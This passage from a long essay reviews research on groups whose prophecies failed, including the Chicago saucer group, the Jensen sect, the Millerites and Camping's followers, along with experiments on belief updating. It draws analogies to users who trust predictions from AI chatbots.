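In his speech, Laughead came close to stating dissonance theory in his own words when he said he had given up so much that he had to believe. But he was answering a plea for encouragement from someone he revered, and he may have sounded surer than he was. He also told Riecken that he would not doubt even if they had to admit to the press the next day that they had been wrong. He was therefore prepared to give up the forecast and keep his faith in its source even before the Christmas message gave him an excuse for its failure.

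Other observers added to the group's confidence. Elizabeth Williams told the Laugheads that she had dreamed of a shining man who saved her from a flood. Martin treated the arrival of Williams and another observer, Frank Nall, as independent confirmation of her own messages. Williams also faked automatic writing for a member of the East Lansing group. When a clinical psychologist came to check on the Laugheads' children, Williams revealed that she was a researcher and told the psychologist to stop investigating. On Christmas Day, after the prophecy had failed, the believers studied Marsh Ray's words for signs that he came from space, and Martin told him that his coming had made it their happiest Christmas.

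*When Prophecy Fails* may present a researcher's deception as data. In January 1955 Riecken claimed to be an "earthly verifier", whose task was to compare the members' accounts with what the space beings already knew. The claim got him interviews and a box of Martin's sealed prophecies. He closed the box with a magical "Seal of Protection" and gave it to Don Salzman, a fellow observer. In the book, a sincere believer called Mark has a sealed box and wants some of his own papers from it, but does not dare to break the seal. The psychologists presented this as an example of belief surviving disconfirmation. If both stories concern the same box, as Kelly thinks, they apparently made the example up.

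According to dissonance theory, believers need company after a failure, and the researchers provided much of that company themselves. Belief that lasted through Christmas is therefore weak evidence of how the group would have behaved without them. Kelly argues that the interference makes the outcome worse for the theory, since the group fell apart despite so much encouragement. But not all of the interference was encouragement, because Riecken first urged the members to admit defeat and then told them that his faith was restored. His reassurance is more relevant to AI oracles, since a chatbot that reassures a user right after a failed prediction also has authority in the believer's eyes and answers when the believer is most in doubt.

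### Martin's retreat and the end of the group

Martin backed away from the prediction in print within about a year. In 1955 she told Gray Barker, the editor of the UFO magazine *The Saucerian*, that she "really didn't expect to be picked up physically". Laughead suggested to Barker that perhaps their spirits had been lifted. Within two years of the failure, Martin told an Arizona newspaper, citing the New Testament, that nobody could know the hour of a cataclysm, even with messages from space.

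Kelly describes this as recanting, which is only partly right. Laughead reinterprets the prediction so that it came true in a spiritual sense. Martin doesn't admit a mistake in her first statement either. She changes her account of what she had expected, although she had sent her followers running outside several times that week to meet a saucer. She does retreat in her statement to the Arizona newspaper, where she gives up the claim to know dates. Kelly is right that none of these remarks matches the book's description of unshaken faith, and the Saucerian interview appeared before the book did.

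For the following decades, the argument relies on what Martin and her followers did not say. Martin renamed herself Sister Thedra and taught new students in California and the American Southwest. Her followers collected her teachings in 24 volumes, and Kelly reports that none of them defends the 1954 prediction or promotes the Christmas message. A woman who learned to receive such messages after a gathering Martin organised in 1986 did not seem to know of the prophecy. In an undated interview, Martin told a different story about her powers, in which Jesus healed her of cancer and she then moved to the Andes.

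This silence is good evidence that Martin did not proselytize for the failed prophecy, since she had receptive students and many years to do it. It is much weaker evidence of what she privately believed. If she still thought that God had cancelled the flood, she had little left to preach about and good reason to avoid an embarrassing subject.

The evidence about the Laugheads has a similar gap. Kelly found no record that either formally recanted. Lillian published an article in *Mystic Magazine* in February 1955 about symbols in supposed alien footprints. It did not mention the flood. That is suggestive, but the magazine may have accepted the article before 21 December or soon after.

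The group did not last long. The police were looking for Martin within days of Christmas, and some believers hid in a house in Winnetka, another Chicago suburb. There Martin still insisted that spacemen had been hidden among the spectators on Christmas Eve. A young follower told Ray that the younger members felt let down because they had built up to something terrific and nothing had happened. Some members gave Martin money to leave the Midwest, which Ray understood as help for her rather than support for the cause. A follower whom the book calls Edna was still writing to Martin in January to ask for messages.

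Before Kelly, and without the archive, a blogger for Discover pointed out that the group had split up a few weeks after the failure and that there was little evidence of anyone except Martin believing for more than a few days. The cause of the split is harder to establish. The psychologists blamed the threat of Martin being sent to a mental hospital and the Laugheads' fight to keep their children, while Kelly blames the loss of belief, and all of this was happening in the same weeks. Kelly also cites the historian Greg Eghigian's finding that local saucer groups of the period often lasted only a few months, so this one might have dissolved soon even if Martin had never named a date.

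### The replies

The psychologists Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones defended dissonance theory in a March 2026 Psychology Today post, in response to Shayla Love's New Yorker article *Is Cognitive Dissonance Actually a Thing?* (2025). They concede that the 1954 study used highly subjective methods that psychologists now rarely use. They argue that this matters little because the theory never predicted that belief would last, and because thousands of experiments have tested it since, including some on contradicted religious beliefs.

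Their defence is a good answer to anyone who thinks the whole theory collapses with one case study. It does not restore the case study's credibility, because the post does not answer the evidence about Riecken, the box or the earlier recruiting. It also leaves the claim about proselytizing without its main evidence, which was *When Prophecy Fails*. An experiment in which students change their attitudes after writing an essay may support the theory in general, but it cannot show that people whose prophecy has failed go out and look for converts.

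Aaron Gulyas, a historian of UFO beliefs, told The Debrief that the study certainly had ethical problems. But Gulyas doubts that they undermine the idea of cognitive dissonance as much as Kelly thinks, and finds the focus on proselytizing narrow. Gulyas said Kelly might have paid more attention to how Martin's and the Laugheads' commitment to UFO belief deepened despite the failed prophecy.

Kelly also says that the psychologists knew their central claims were false. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter in the thread *Debunking When Prophecy Fails* replied that Kelly shows more interference than the book admitted, but does not show that the psychologists knew they were wrong. The distinction is fair, but the evidence that they knew is stronger on some points than on others. Festinger and Schachter used the word "proselytizing" for the session with the five boys, so they almost certainly knew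 about recruiting before the flood date. If Kelly is right about the box, it is hard to explain as an honest error. It is less clear whether they knew that belief was dying. They stopped observing early in 1955, when Edna was still asking for messages, and they may have sincerely expected the leaders' faith to last.

### What Martin and the Laugheads kept

Gulyas and Kelly disagree partly because they ask about different beliefs. Kelly applies the psychologists' own standard to the Chicago group. The psychologists thought the Millerites, who expected Christ to return in 1844, should have given up their sect when he did not come, but not Christianity. By that standard, only continued faith in Martin's prophecy or in the Christmas message would count as persisting in a refuted belief, and believing in UFOs after December 1954 does not.

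This is a reasonable way to separate the forecast from the worldview, but it leaves out the source of the messages. Martin never stopped trusting the messages she received. She and the Laugheads later went to Latin America with another occult writer, George Hunt Williamson, to study messages from space. By then, Martin and the Laugheads had dropped the forecast, or at least stopped promoting it, but they still believed that beings in space were sending people information. Both Kelly and the book's defenders can accept this.

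Little is recorded about the other followers. Many had explored similar ideas before they met Martin, and Kelly notes that some stayed among UFO believers after they left her. This group seems to have given up the forecast and Martin but kept the worldview.

In May 1955 the Laugheads and their eldest daughter again waited for a saucer, this time on a date given by a Detroit medium, Neva Dell Hunter. Hunter had earlier warned people against attaching weight to any particular date for the flood. Kelly rightly uses the episode to show that the Laugheads were no longer following Martin's prophecy, but it also shows that one plain failure had not made them wary of the next promise of the same kind.

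Martin was still warning of a flood thirty years after the saucers failed to come. *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation* (Melton, 1985), an article on failed prophecies by a scholar of American religion, opens with a message attributed to "Mrs. Keech, 1985". It warns of great winds, raging fires and floods like torrents, and promises that obedient servants will come to no harm. The disaster and the rescue of the faithful are the same as in her earlier prophecy, but this message gives no date on which it could fail.

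## What happened to other groups whose prophecies failed

Because observers had influenced the Chicago group so much, later researchers looked for other groups that had named a date. They found that ordinary members rarely recruited harder after the date passed. Scholars still disagree about whether such groups usually survive.

### Pentecostals in fallout shelters

The psychologists Jane Allyn Hardyck and Marcia Braden published an early follow-up in 1962, about a Pentecostal group whose prophet, "Mrs. Shepard", sometimes uttered messages that members believed came from God. Members concluded that a nuclear war would soon kill a third of humanity, and that God would then give them miraculous powers to heal the survivors. They built shelters fifty miles from a city where they expected a bomb to fall, and 135 people went underground on 4 July. According to *When The Bombs Drop* (Balch, Farnsworth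 and Wilkins, 1983), 103 of them stayed for 42 days, until Mrs. Shepard told them to come out.

A few hours later the group met in its church. As Melton recounts, Mrs. Shepard asked whether they had been victorious, and they answered together that they had. They reread the written record of her messages and decided that none had predicted an imminent attack. They concluded that they had misread the messages and that God had used the episode to test them and to warn a sleeping world. They still thought war was near. Reporters had followed them throughout, so they had an audience, but they made no effort to convert anyone.

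Hardyck and Braden suggested that Festinger and his colleagues had left out two conditions. The first is that outsiders ridicule the believers, which gives them more reason to justify themselves. The second is that support within the group is not too strong, because members who reassure one another well enough don't need converts. The second condition makes the theory harder to refute, because believers must now have enough support to keep their belief but not so much that recruiting becomes unnecessary, and nobody has said how much is too much.

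Hardyck and Braden also relied on interviews and testimonies given after the event. Balch and colleagues distrust such accounts because members of unconventional religions often hide their doubts from outsiders. The 32 people who left the shelters early, almost a quarter of the group, may have felt less victorious than those who stayed.

### A Baha'i sect on the day of its prophecy

The sociologist Robert Balch observed a failed prophecy from inside a small sect that had broken away from the Baha'i Faith. Its leader was Leland Jensen, a chiropractor in Missoula, Montana. While in prison for a sexual offence against a 15-year-old patient, Jensen came to believe he was Joshua, a high priest in the biblical book of Zechariah. He predicted that a nuclear war would begin at 5:55 p.m. on 29 April 1980, and about 150 people in four states planned to take shelter. Jensen had written that any religion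 unable to name the day and hour lacked divine guidance, so by his own standard a wrong date would discredit all his teachings.

Balch and his students began joining the group's activities, with Jensen's permission, about a month before the date. They waited with believers in three shelters and interviewed 41 followers over the next six months. They judged that the group met all five conditions under which dissonance theory predicts stronger belief and more recruiting.

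In the community shelter, 5:55 passed almost without comment. People went on with last-minute jobs, and some slipped out through a partly installed door. At about 8:30 a large group, including Balch, went to a restaurant, where nobody mentioned the bombs. By midnight, two-thirds of the people who had been in the shelter that afternoon had left.

Jensen first moved the date to 7 May. He then added four pages to his latest book, arguing that Noah too had predicted the flood more than once before it came. Next, a caller told him that the Soviet Union had launched an armed satellite at the predicted moment. His followers liked the comparison with Noah but mostly doubted the satellite story. Few prepared for 7 May, and apparently none believed in a third date later that month. Jensen later admitted that he had been "grasping at straws".

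About 80 people ate together on the eve of the expected war. Only 36 came to the group's first meeting after the failure, on 16 May, and only 11 came on 27 September. These figures exaggerate the loss of belief, since some of the 80 were friends and relatives who knew little about Jensen, and some believers stayed away because they were exhausted or tired of quarrels. After six months, Balch's team could find only four people in Missoula who had stopped believing in Jensen, though three of them had been central to the group. Outside Montana, almost everyone abandoned him, including the whole Arkansas group. The evidence for the other states comes from only eight interviews, so the exact numbers there are uncertain.

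Jensen's followers had a duty to recruit before the date, but they stopped after it passed. On 16 May he brought a box of his books and told them to "teach as you never have before", but nobody took a copy. By 1982 the group had slowly started recruiting again, with newer members doing most of it.

Balch and colleagues think that Jensen's followers fared worse than the Pentecostals because they were apart and had no prompt explanation for the failure. An intercom linked the Pentecostals' shelters, so leaders could answer doubts at once. Jensen's followers had to wait for news by word of mouth. In Chicago, believers who had faced the failure alone were the most likely to leave. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on three groups that differed in many other ways, and in Chicago the observers helped to restore morale.

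A chatbot's reply should preserve a lone user's belief if belief depends on a fast explanation, but it should have much less effect if belief depends on human company.

### Twenty failed dates in fifteen years

Jensen's sect kept naming dates. In *Fifteen Years of Failed Prophecy* (1997), Balch, Domitrovich and colleagues observed the sect over three more periods and counted 20 specific predictions between 1979 and 1995. Jensen made the first two, which were for war in 1980 and a collision with Halley's comet in 1986. His deputy, Neal Chase, made the other 18, most of them about a nuclear bomb in New York.

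The two leaders explained the failures in seven ways:

1. The prediction had come true spiritually. When the comet missed, Jensen said that a "spiritual stone" had hit the earth.
2. It had come true physically, but in an unexpected form. Jensen matched the reporters' phone calls in 1980 to a verse in Revelation about an angel pouring a bowl into the air.
3. Someone had miscalculated the date.
4. It was only a prediction, which fallible people had worked out from scripture, and not a prophecy from God.
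5. The leaders had a duty to warn the public even if they were unsure.
6. God had granted more time.
7. God had been testing the believers.

Chase reinterpreted a near miss in New York as a success. He had predicted a nuclear explosion there for 29 November 1992. On 26 February 1993, terrorists set off a conventional bomb at the World Trade Center. Chase found a biblical phrase about "a season and a time", took a season to mean three months, and announced that the delay had been part of the prophecy. Someone who makes enough predictions will get such opportunities by luck. If each predicted date has a one in twenty chance of falling near an event that a believer could claim as a fulfilment, the chance of at least one match in twenty predictions is 64%. A chatbot that makes hundreds of predictions for one user will produce many more matches.

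Leaders and followers reacted differently. After each failure Jensen and Chase sent more press releases, including some to the Vatican and the United Nations. In October 1994, after many failed predictions, Chase claimed "a 100 percent track record". The leaders' behavior is close to what dissonance theory predicts. Their followers began making excuses before the dates arrived. In 1986 some suggested that the comet might be a distraction or a test, and others said that Jensen was "only a man". They built no shelters for the comet. By the 1990s the members who had lived through the earlier failures made almost no preparations. A former officer of the group's governing council said, "I think we're immune to it now", and one of Jensen's staunchest supporters advised newcomers to ignore Chase's dates.

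Balch and colleagues call this a culture of dissonance reduction, but much of it also looks like members revising their beliefs in light of the evidence. People who had seen several dates fail expected less of the next one and stopped spending money on it. They gave up the forecasts but kept their faith in Jensen's mission and in Baha'i teachings. It is harder to explain in this way why their trust in Jensen fell so little, since he had approved every date. In 1994 the sect still had 66 members in Montana and fewer than 20 elsewhere. Those who left in the 1990s mostly blamed doctrinal disputes and the council's intrusion into their private lives.

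The difference between leaders and followers may affect who proselytizes for an AI oracle. Someone who publishes a chatbot's predictions has a reputation to protect, as Jensen and Chase did, and has to explain a failure in public. Balch's team suspected in 1980 that explaining a failure to outsiders makes people act like believers, whatever they privately feel. A user who has told nobody about a prediction doesn't face that pressure.

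### Larger movements

Jehovah's Witnesses are the obvious example of a religion that survived its failed prophecies. They number more than 8.8 million (Chu and Peltonen, *Jehovah’s Witnesses*). In 1925 their predecessors, the Bible Students, expected Abraham, David and other biblical figures to rise from the dead and govern the earth. The Watchtower's *1925—One Hundred Years Ago* (2025), the organisation's own account, acknowledges the disappointment under the heading "Expectation postponed" and says most members stayed busy preaching.

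Attendance figures suggest a heavier loss. A critical blog post, *Look! I Am With You All the Days* (2013), quotes figures from the organisation's books showing that 90,434 people attended the annual memorial service in 1925 and 17,380 in 1928, a fall of 81%. But a contributor to the forum thread *rare memorial attendance 1928* wonders whether the 1928 figure leaves out countries other than the United States. Attendance probably fell, but the percentage is unreliable.

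Many Witnesses later expected the end in 1975. Singelenberg (1989), in *It Separated the Wheat from the Chaff*, found that Dutch Witnesses' missionary activity rose significantly before that year and fell by a similar amount afterwards. Kelly cites a 1970 study by the sociologist Joseph Zygmunt that also found less recruiting after the Witnesses' earlier prophecies failed. The Dutch decline may not mean that the failure discouraged members from preaching, since it only returned activity to about its earlier level. Members may have had an urgent warning to deliver before 1975 and none afterwards. Singelenberg also questions whether the case tests dissonance theory at all, because the organisation had worded the prophecy ambiguously.

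Recruiting doesn't always fall after a prophecy fails. Many members of Lubavitch, a Hasidic Jewish movement, believed that their leader, the Rebbe, was the Messiah, but he died in 1994 without revealing himself as such. *What Really Happens When Prophecy Fails*, a study of the movement, reports that his followers continued their missionary work at the same high level. The movement split over whether he was still the Messiah, and some members believe that he never died.

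The Millerites were the largest American movement whose prophecy failed on a single public date. Their founder, William Miller, calculated from the Bible that Christ would return in the early 1840s, and the last date was 22 October 1844. Melton puts the number of Millerites at about 50,000. Miller admitted his error, but most of his followers were unwilling to do so. Some set new dates, each accepted by fewer people than the one before.

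Hiram Edson, a Millerite in New York State, found an explanation that lasted longer. He and others had waited in his barn until midnight. The next day those who remained prayed together and set out to encourage other disappointed believers. On the way, Edson concluded that 22 October had been the right date for a different event: Christ had entered the innermost room of the heavenly temple that day instead of coming to earth. The Seventh-day Adventist church grew from the believers who accepted this.

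*When Prophecy Fails* said that the Millerite movement had virtually disappeared by the spring of 1845, and Melton objects that there are several million Millerites today. Both accounts are incomplete. The Seventh-day Adventists had only about 3,500 members when they formally organised in 1863. Even allowing for other Adventist churches, the later millions are mostly descendants and converts, so they are poor evidence of what the original 50,000 Millerites did. The delay in Christ's return still causes trouble. *The Fragmenting of Apocalypticism within a Denominationalizing Sect* (Lawson, 2019) describes considerable tension among North American Adventists over the belief that he will return soon.

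| Group and date | Main evidence | Membership | Conviction | Recruiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentecostals in shelters | Interviews and testimonies afterwards | 103 of 135 stayed underground for 42 days | Firm, by members' own account | No attempt |
| Baha'i sect, 1980 | Observers present, 41 interviews | About 150 planned to shelter; most outside Montana later left | Badly shaken | Stopped, then resumed by 1982 |
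| Baha'i sect, 1986–1995 | Repeated observation | Fewer than 90 in 1994 | Weak in the dates, lasting in Jensen | No increase among ordinary members |
| Bible Students, 1925 | Attendance figures and official histories | Probably fell | Some disappointment | Continued, by the organisation's account |
| Dutch Witnesses, 1975 | Missionary activity | – | – | Rose before the date, fell by a similar amount after it |
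| Lubavitch, 1994 | Case study of followers | Split into factions | Some still see the Rebbe as the Messiah | Unchanged |
| Millerites, 1844 | Historical records | About 50,000, who then divided | Miller admitted error; others reinterpreted or chose new dates | Edson's group turned to fellow believers |

### The case for survival

Melton argues that outsiders misjudge these groups because they notice only the prediction. Members also have other beliefs, rituals and friendships that can sustain them when a prediction fails. Melton writes that "within religious groups, prophecy seldom fails", because members come to believe that the prophecy was misunderstood.

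In 1972 Zygmunt listed three ways for a group to adapt. It can admit that the date was wrong, blame someone for interfering, or claim that the prophecy was at least partly fulfilled. Melton thinks that groups usually claim fulfilment in the long term, and that they get there by two processes. In *spiritualization*, they decide that the promised visible event happened invisibly. In *reaffirmation*, they repair their ties by praying, singing and encouraging one another. Edson's group did both within a day.

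Melton's example of the Universal Link is closer to an online community. This loose network of spiritual groups in Europe and the United States formed around visions reported by an Englishman, Richard Grave. Grave said a being called Truth had told him that it would reveal itself "through the medium of nuclear evolution" by Christmas morning 1967. Members spent six years spreading the message. When nothing visible happened, they were too scattered to give one another much direct support, and they did not noticeably increase their recruiting. Nellie Cain, who belonged to a group in Michigan, wrote that people had taken the words too literally. A year later she was describing a great invisible outpouring of cosmic energy, a reinterpretation made easy by the vagueness of the prophecy.

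In 1814, the English prophet Joanna Southcott announced at the age of 64 that she would bear a divine child named Shiloh, and several doctors confirmed the pregnancy. No child came, and she died soon afterwards. George Turner, a follower, taught that Shiloh had gone straight from the womb to heaven, and most believers stayed. His explanation lasted because nobody could check it. But Turner then predicted that Shiloh would return in 1820, which believers could check, and he lost all credibility when Shiloh did not appear. Another leader, John Wroe, took over by arguing that believers faced a period of testing with no fixed end.

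The sociologist Lorne Dawson reached a similar conclusion in a 1999 review. As Kelly notes, Dawson warned against relying on the Chicago study because so many of the participants were researchers, and he thought the study overemphasized proselytizing. But he still concluded that many groups survive failed prophecies. He has identified four conditions that help them: how well a group's teachings prepare its members, what they do together before the date, how quickly and thoroughly leaders respond, and how much support remains for those who keep believing. Jensen's followers had prepared intensively in 1980, but their leader's explanations were slow and haphazard. The list can help explain a known outcome. To show that it also predicts outcomes, researchers would have to assess groups before their predicted dates and then check which ones survived.

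### Kelly's recount and survivorship bias

Kelly (2023), in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, argues against Melton and Dawson that the most common outcome in the published case studies is the end of the group. Both counted the Chicago group as a survivor, although it dissolved almost at once. Kelly finds that of Melton's five cases of survival, two disintegrated immediately, one lost a great many members, and nobody can verify what became of another. Dawson also counted a Canadian group, the Institute of Applied Metaphysics, as a survivor, although according to Dawson's source the group no longer existed.

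Kelly also argues that the literature suffers from *survivorship bias*, the error of judging from groups that lasted because those that collapsed left few traces. A surviving church keeps archives, while a dozen people who disband after a failed prophecy may leave no record. If 20 of 100 groups survived a failed prophecy, and scholars heard of nine in ten survivors but only one in five of the rest, they would know of 18 survivors and 16 collapses. They would conclude that slightly more than half of all groups survive, when only 20 of the 100 did.

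This bias strengthens Kelly's recount. If collapse is the most common outcome among the groups scholars know about, it is probably even more common among those they have missed. But the recount does not show that failed prophecies cause collapse, since small groups such as the saucer groups of the 1950s often dissolved within months anyway. To measure the effect of a failure, researchers would need to compare groups that made predictions with similar groups that made none, and choose all the groups before anyone knew the outcome.

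The fate of a group is also an unreliable guide to what its members believe. Jensen's sect survived, but most of its members stopped taking the dates seriously. Some of Martin's followers kept their beliefs about UFOs after their group dissolved. Kelly's results therefore suggest that a community built around an AI oracle would be fragile, but they don't show that its former members would stop consulting the AI.

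Case studies are still the best evidence of how a response develops. Balch's team watched people leave a shelter without discussing why, and heard former enthusiasts say within days that they had always been sceptical. Many members' later recollections did not match what observers had seen. An interviewer who arrived six months later would have heard only the revised accounts. But a handful of groups, chosen because they were accessible or famous, cannot show how often believers revise their beliefs, become more committed or leave.

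### Accepted authority and personal revelation

Kelly's most useful claim for the AI case is that groups that base their predictions on a widely accepted authority, such as the Bible, do better after a failure than groups that depend on personal revelation or on a leader who claims divinity or psychic powers.

When a prophecy fails, believers who rely on a widely accepted authority can blame something other than that authority. According to the Watchtower Online Library, the Bible Students who stayed firm in 1925 recognised a mistake but held that "in no respect had God's Word failed". Take a believer who is 99% sure of the Bible and, independently, 60% sure of the calculation that produced a date. If the event had to happen unless one of them was wrong, a failure lowers confidence in the Bible only to about 98%, while confidence in the calculation falls to between 1% and 2%. A follower who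 hardly doubts that a prophet reports God's messages correctly is more like the user who was 95% sure of a chatbot. This follower has little else to blame, and so should lose much more confidence in the prophet's gift than the first believer loses in the Bible.

The claim is plausible, but the comparison is imperfect. Groups that rely on the Bible may last longer because they can recruit from millions of people who already accept it, and because their members have other churches and traditions to draw on. Some groups also fit both categories. Jensen, for example, took his dates from scripture but said that an unseen presence had told him in prison who he was.

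For most users, an AI system resembles a widely accepted authority, because they see it give correct answers about recipes, tax forms and computer code. Someone who gets a bad forecast can blame the wording of the question, an old version of the model or a lack of information, and go on trusting AI in general. Much of this trust is justified, because it comes from past successes that have little to do with the failed forecast.

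The AI is more like a personal revelation for a user who believes that a particular chatbot has awakened or has chosen them to receive messages. Nobody else recognises that chatbot as an authority, and a rival model can't replace it. If Kelly's pattern holds for individuals, a clear failure should do this belief more damage. Such a user has a complete written record, which followers of a visionary often lack. They can check it and find that the chatbot plainly promised something, or they can do what the Pentecostals did and reinterpret the messages so that they no longer seem to contain a prediction.

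### QAnon and the Browning earthquake forecast

QAnon resembles an online community with an unseen oracle more than any church does. From October 2017 an anonymous poster called Q published cryptic messages on internet forums, and followers interpreted them together. Many expected mass arrests of a supposed secret cabal before Donald Trump's term ended on 20 January 2021. Joe Biden took office that day and the arrests did not happen. Some followers wrote that they had been fooled, and others moved the date to 4 March. Q had stopped posting in December and offered no explanation, so followers had to supply their own, as many of Jensen's did in the first days after his prediction failed. Unlike Jensen's followers, QAnon believers could find other believers online at any hour.

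It is hard to say how many people responded in each way. Those who gave up quietly also stopped posting, so anyone reading the forums afterwards saw mainly those who still believed, which is survivorship bias again. Twitter had also removed more than 70,000 QAnon-linked accounts earlier that month, so a fall in posts may not mean that people had stopped believing. Opinion polls about a secret cabal avoid both problems, but they measure a worldview that a person can hold without ever having trusted Q or expected arrests on a particular day.

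Iben Browning, a climate consultant with a doctorate in zoology, made an earthquake forecast that looked scientific. Citing the tidal pull of the sun and moon, he gave roughly even odds of a major earthquake on the New Madrid fault in the central United States around 3 December 1990. Seismologists rejected his method, but many schools closed and reporters gathered in the town of New Madrid. No major earthquake occurred.

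Browning's forecast gave a 50% chance that no earthquake would happen that week. A resident might have thought the method was equally likely to work as stated or to be worthless, and that an earthquake that week was extremely unlikely if the method was worthless. A quiet week should then have lowered the resident's confidence in the method only from 50% to 33%. Closing a school does not show that anyone was convinced either, since a small chance of a disaster can justify losing a few days of lessons. Many people who act on an AI system's forecast may also be taking a precaution, and they would have little belief to defend when nothing happens.

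## Experiments on people whose beliefs are contradicted

Observers of a prophetic group usually have to rely on what followers say they believe. An experiment on Harold Camping's followers tested their beliefs by offering them money. Other experimenters have given contradicting evidence to some volunteers and compared them with similar volunteers who did not receive it. Most of these volunteers had much less at stake than people who expect the world to end.

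### Camping's followers before and after 21 May 2011

Camping was president of Family Radio, a large Christian network in the United States. He taught that the saved would rise to heaven on 21 May 2011, and that everyone else would suffer until God destroyed the world on 21 October. Money would be useless to both groups after 21 May, so a sincere follower should refuse even a large sum payable after that date.

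Augenblick and colleagues tested this on two Sundays in May, at a table outside Camping's Bible study in Alameda, California. Each volunteer saw a picture of 50 balls marked with amounts from $1 to $500, and circled every amount they would rather have in four weeks than $5 that day. The researchers then flipped coins to decide whether the choices would count. If they did, the researchers drew a ball. Volunteers who had circled its amount got a postdated cheque for that sum, and the others got $5 at once. Under these rules, nobody could gain by misreporting what they preferred.

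The comparison group came from a Seventh-day Adventist church in San Francisco. Adventists also expect a Judgment Day, but their church rejects setting dates for it. Those in the sample put the chance of it coming in their lifetimes at about 40% on average. If Camping's followers had turned down the later money because they distrusted the cheques or misunderstood the task, the Adventists would probably have turned it down too.

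The final sample was small, with 23 followers and 29 Adventists. Of the followers, 22 preferred $5 now to any amount up to $500 in four weeks, and the other would wait for $200. The median Adventist would wait for $7. If the 22 followers were otherwise as patient as the median Adventist, they would also have waited for $7 had they been certain that the world would continue. On that assumption, their refusal of $500 means they put the chance of the world continuing at no more than 7 in 500, or 1.4%. They were therefore at least 98.6% sure of the prophecy, which agrees with what most followers said in the questionnaire.

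The researchers also varied how much money people gave up, on average, by acting on their belief. Some volunteers had a 50% chance that their choice would count, and others about 6%. Someone who took every amount above $5 could expect $79 if the choice counted, so insisting on $5 cost about $37 on average in the first group and less than $5 in the second. The followers chose the same way in both groups. The experiment had so few people that it could have missed a modest effect of the amount at stake, and it doesn't show what they would have done for $50,000.

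The experiment is good evidence that the followers meant what they said. Their choices were private, so they weren't trying to impress one another. But believers would have thought God could see their choices, and accepting money payable in June might have felt like a lapse of faith. About half of the people approached declined after reading the consent form. Some objected that the task resembled gambling or work on the Sabbath, and they were probably among the stricter believers.

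The researchers had promised anonymity, so they could not contact the same people again after 21 May. Instead, they collected the 1,538 posts made on an online forum about the prophecy in the month before the date and the month after. In the last days before 21 May, members wrote about faith and hope and said goodbye to one another. The Rapture was supposed to begin at sunset in New Zealand's time zone and follow the sunset around the world. Two hours after that time, the forum's moderator posted a 6,600-word essay arguing that Camping had misread the time and that the event would come at midnight in Jerusalem. Members endorsed this in eight posts within a few hours. When midnight passed, someone pointed out that the calculation had ignored daylight saving time, which allowed another hour.

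Members kept proposing new times, usually within a day, until Camping announced on 23 May that a spiritual judgment had taken place. Many then conceded that the date might have been wrong, or that the judgment might have been invisible, but remained sure of God and of a future judgment.

The first change of time is less irrational than it looks. Suppose a follower was 98.6% sure of the exact hour, gave a 1% chance that Camping was right about the event but slightly wrong about the time, and gave only a 0.4% chance that nothing would happen at all. Once the hour passes, by Bayes' rule the follower should be 71% sure of the slightly later time. The mistake was being so sure of the prophecy before the date. A second and third postponement are harder to defend, since each rules out more of the small chance that the follower had given to a delay.

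As with the QAnon forums, survivorship bias makes it impossible to say how many followers reacted this way, and the eight endorsements may represent a small minority of readers. After the world did not end on 21 October either, Camping himself published a letter in March 2012 in which he called his prediction sinful and offered no new date.

### Whether contrary evidence strengthens belief

Augenblick and colleagues measured belief before a failure but not after it. In 1975, the psychologist C. Daniel Batson measured belief before and after presenting contradicting evidence to 50 girls from the youth programme of a Presbyterian church in New Jersey. The girls first said publicly whether they believed that Jesus was the Son of God. Batson then gave them an invented news article about ancient letters in which early Christians admitted to faking the resurrection, and measured their beliefs again.

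The article had little effect on believers who dismissed it, but those who accepted it as true became more strongly committed to their faith. Batson thought the public declaration had tied them to their belief. In a passage reprinted in the blog post *Rational processing or rationalization?* (2012), he warned that making believers face the facts may drive them into "even more fervent adherence" to their position.

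Batson's experiment is probably the closest thing to a laboratory demonstration of doubling down, but its result is fragile. It depends on the believers who accepted the article, who were only some of the 50 girls. Their own acceptance put them in that group, so they may have differed from the others to begin with. It is also odd to be convinced that the resurrection was a hoax and yet become surer that Jesus was divine. A girl whose faith had just been attacked, in a room full of friends from church, may have ticked the strongest answer to show loyalty. Batson's title refers to a "stated" belief, and his experiment had no equivalent of the $500 offer to test whether the girls' answers were sincere.

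Political scientists later reported a similar result, the *backfire effect*, in which a correction strengthens the belief it was meant to correct. In *When Corrections Fail* (2010), Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler had students read a news story suggesting that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion. Some versions added that inspectors had found no such weapons. Conservatives who read the correction became more likely to believe that Iraq had had the weapons.

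The backfire effect has mostly disappeared in larger studies. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter (2019) tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,100 people. They chose divisive issues on which a backfire seemed likely, and found no correction that reliably produced one. On average, corrections made people's beliefs more accurate, even when their politics gave them a reason to resist. Briony Swire-Thompson and colleagues (2022) found that apparent backfires were more common on survey questions that people answered inconsistently over time, so some of the earlier cases may have been noise. Nyhan has also changed his view, and concluded in a 2021 review that corrections usually make beliefs more accurate. He concluded that false beliefs last because the improvement fades and because politicians and media keep repeating the false claims.

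Another experiment separated belief in a claim from trust in the person who made it. During the 2016 US presidential campaign, Nyhan, Porter, Reifler and Wood showed people fact-checks of statements by Donald Trump. *Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?* (2020) reported that even his supporters' factual beliefs became more accurate, but their attitudes towards him did not measurably change. Jensen's Baha'i followers similarly stopped preparing for his dates but kept their faith in him. However, people may support a politician for many reasons besides accuracy, while someone who consults an AI oracle only for its forecasts has fewer reasons to overlook a wrong one.

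Most people who read a correction about weapons or crime figures have never given up a job or a home for their beliefs, so they do not meet the conditions under which dissonance theory predicts stronger belief. The evidence against backfire in these studies therefore applies best to casual users whose chatbot wrongly predicted an election result.

Scientists are a harder test because some have built careers on the effects they study. McDiarmid (2021) followed 1,096 psychologists while several large projects repeated well-known experiments. The psychologists read about each original study, said how strongly they believed in the effect, and later saw the results of the replication. When an effect failed to appear, they lowered their belief by about as much as they had said they would. But they changed their beliefs less than someone who trusted the new results should have under a Bayesian model.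 Psychologists with a personal stake in an effect did not seem to update less than the others.

People thus usually seem to update too little on contrary evidence, which can be enough to make a belief last a long time. The user in the earlier example is 90% sure that an oracle is reliable, and their confidence should fall to 64% after one miss and 26% after two. If they give each miss only half its proper weight, dividing the odds by the square root of five instead of by five, their confidence falls to 80% and then to 64%. Four misses would then lower their confidence only as much as two should. An observer who met this user after the second miss would see that they still trusted the oracle and might conclude that they had doubled down, although their trust had fallen both times.

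### Whether people adjust their beliefs to fit their actions

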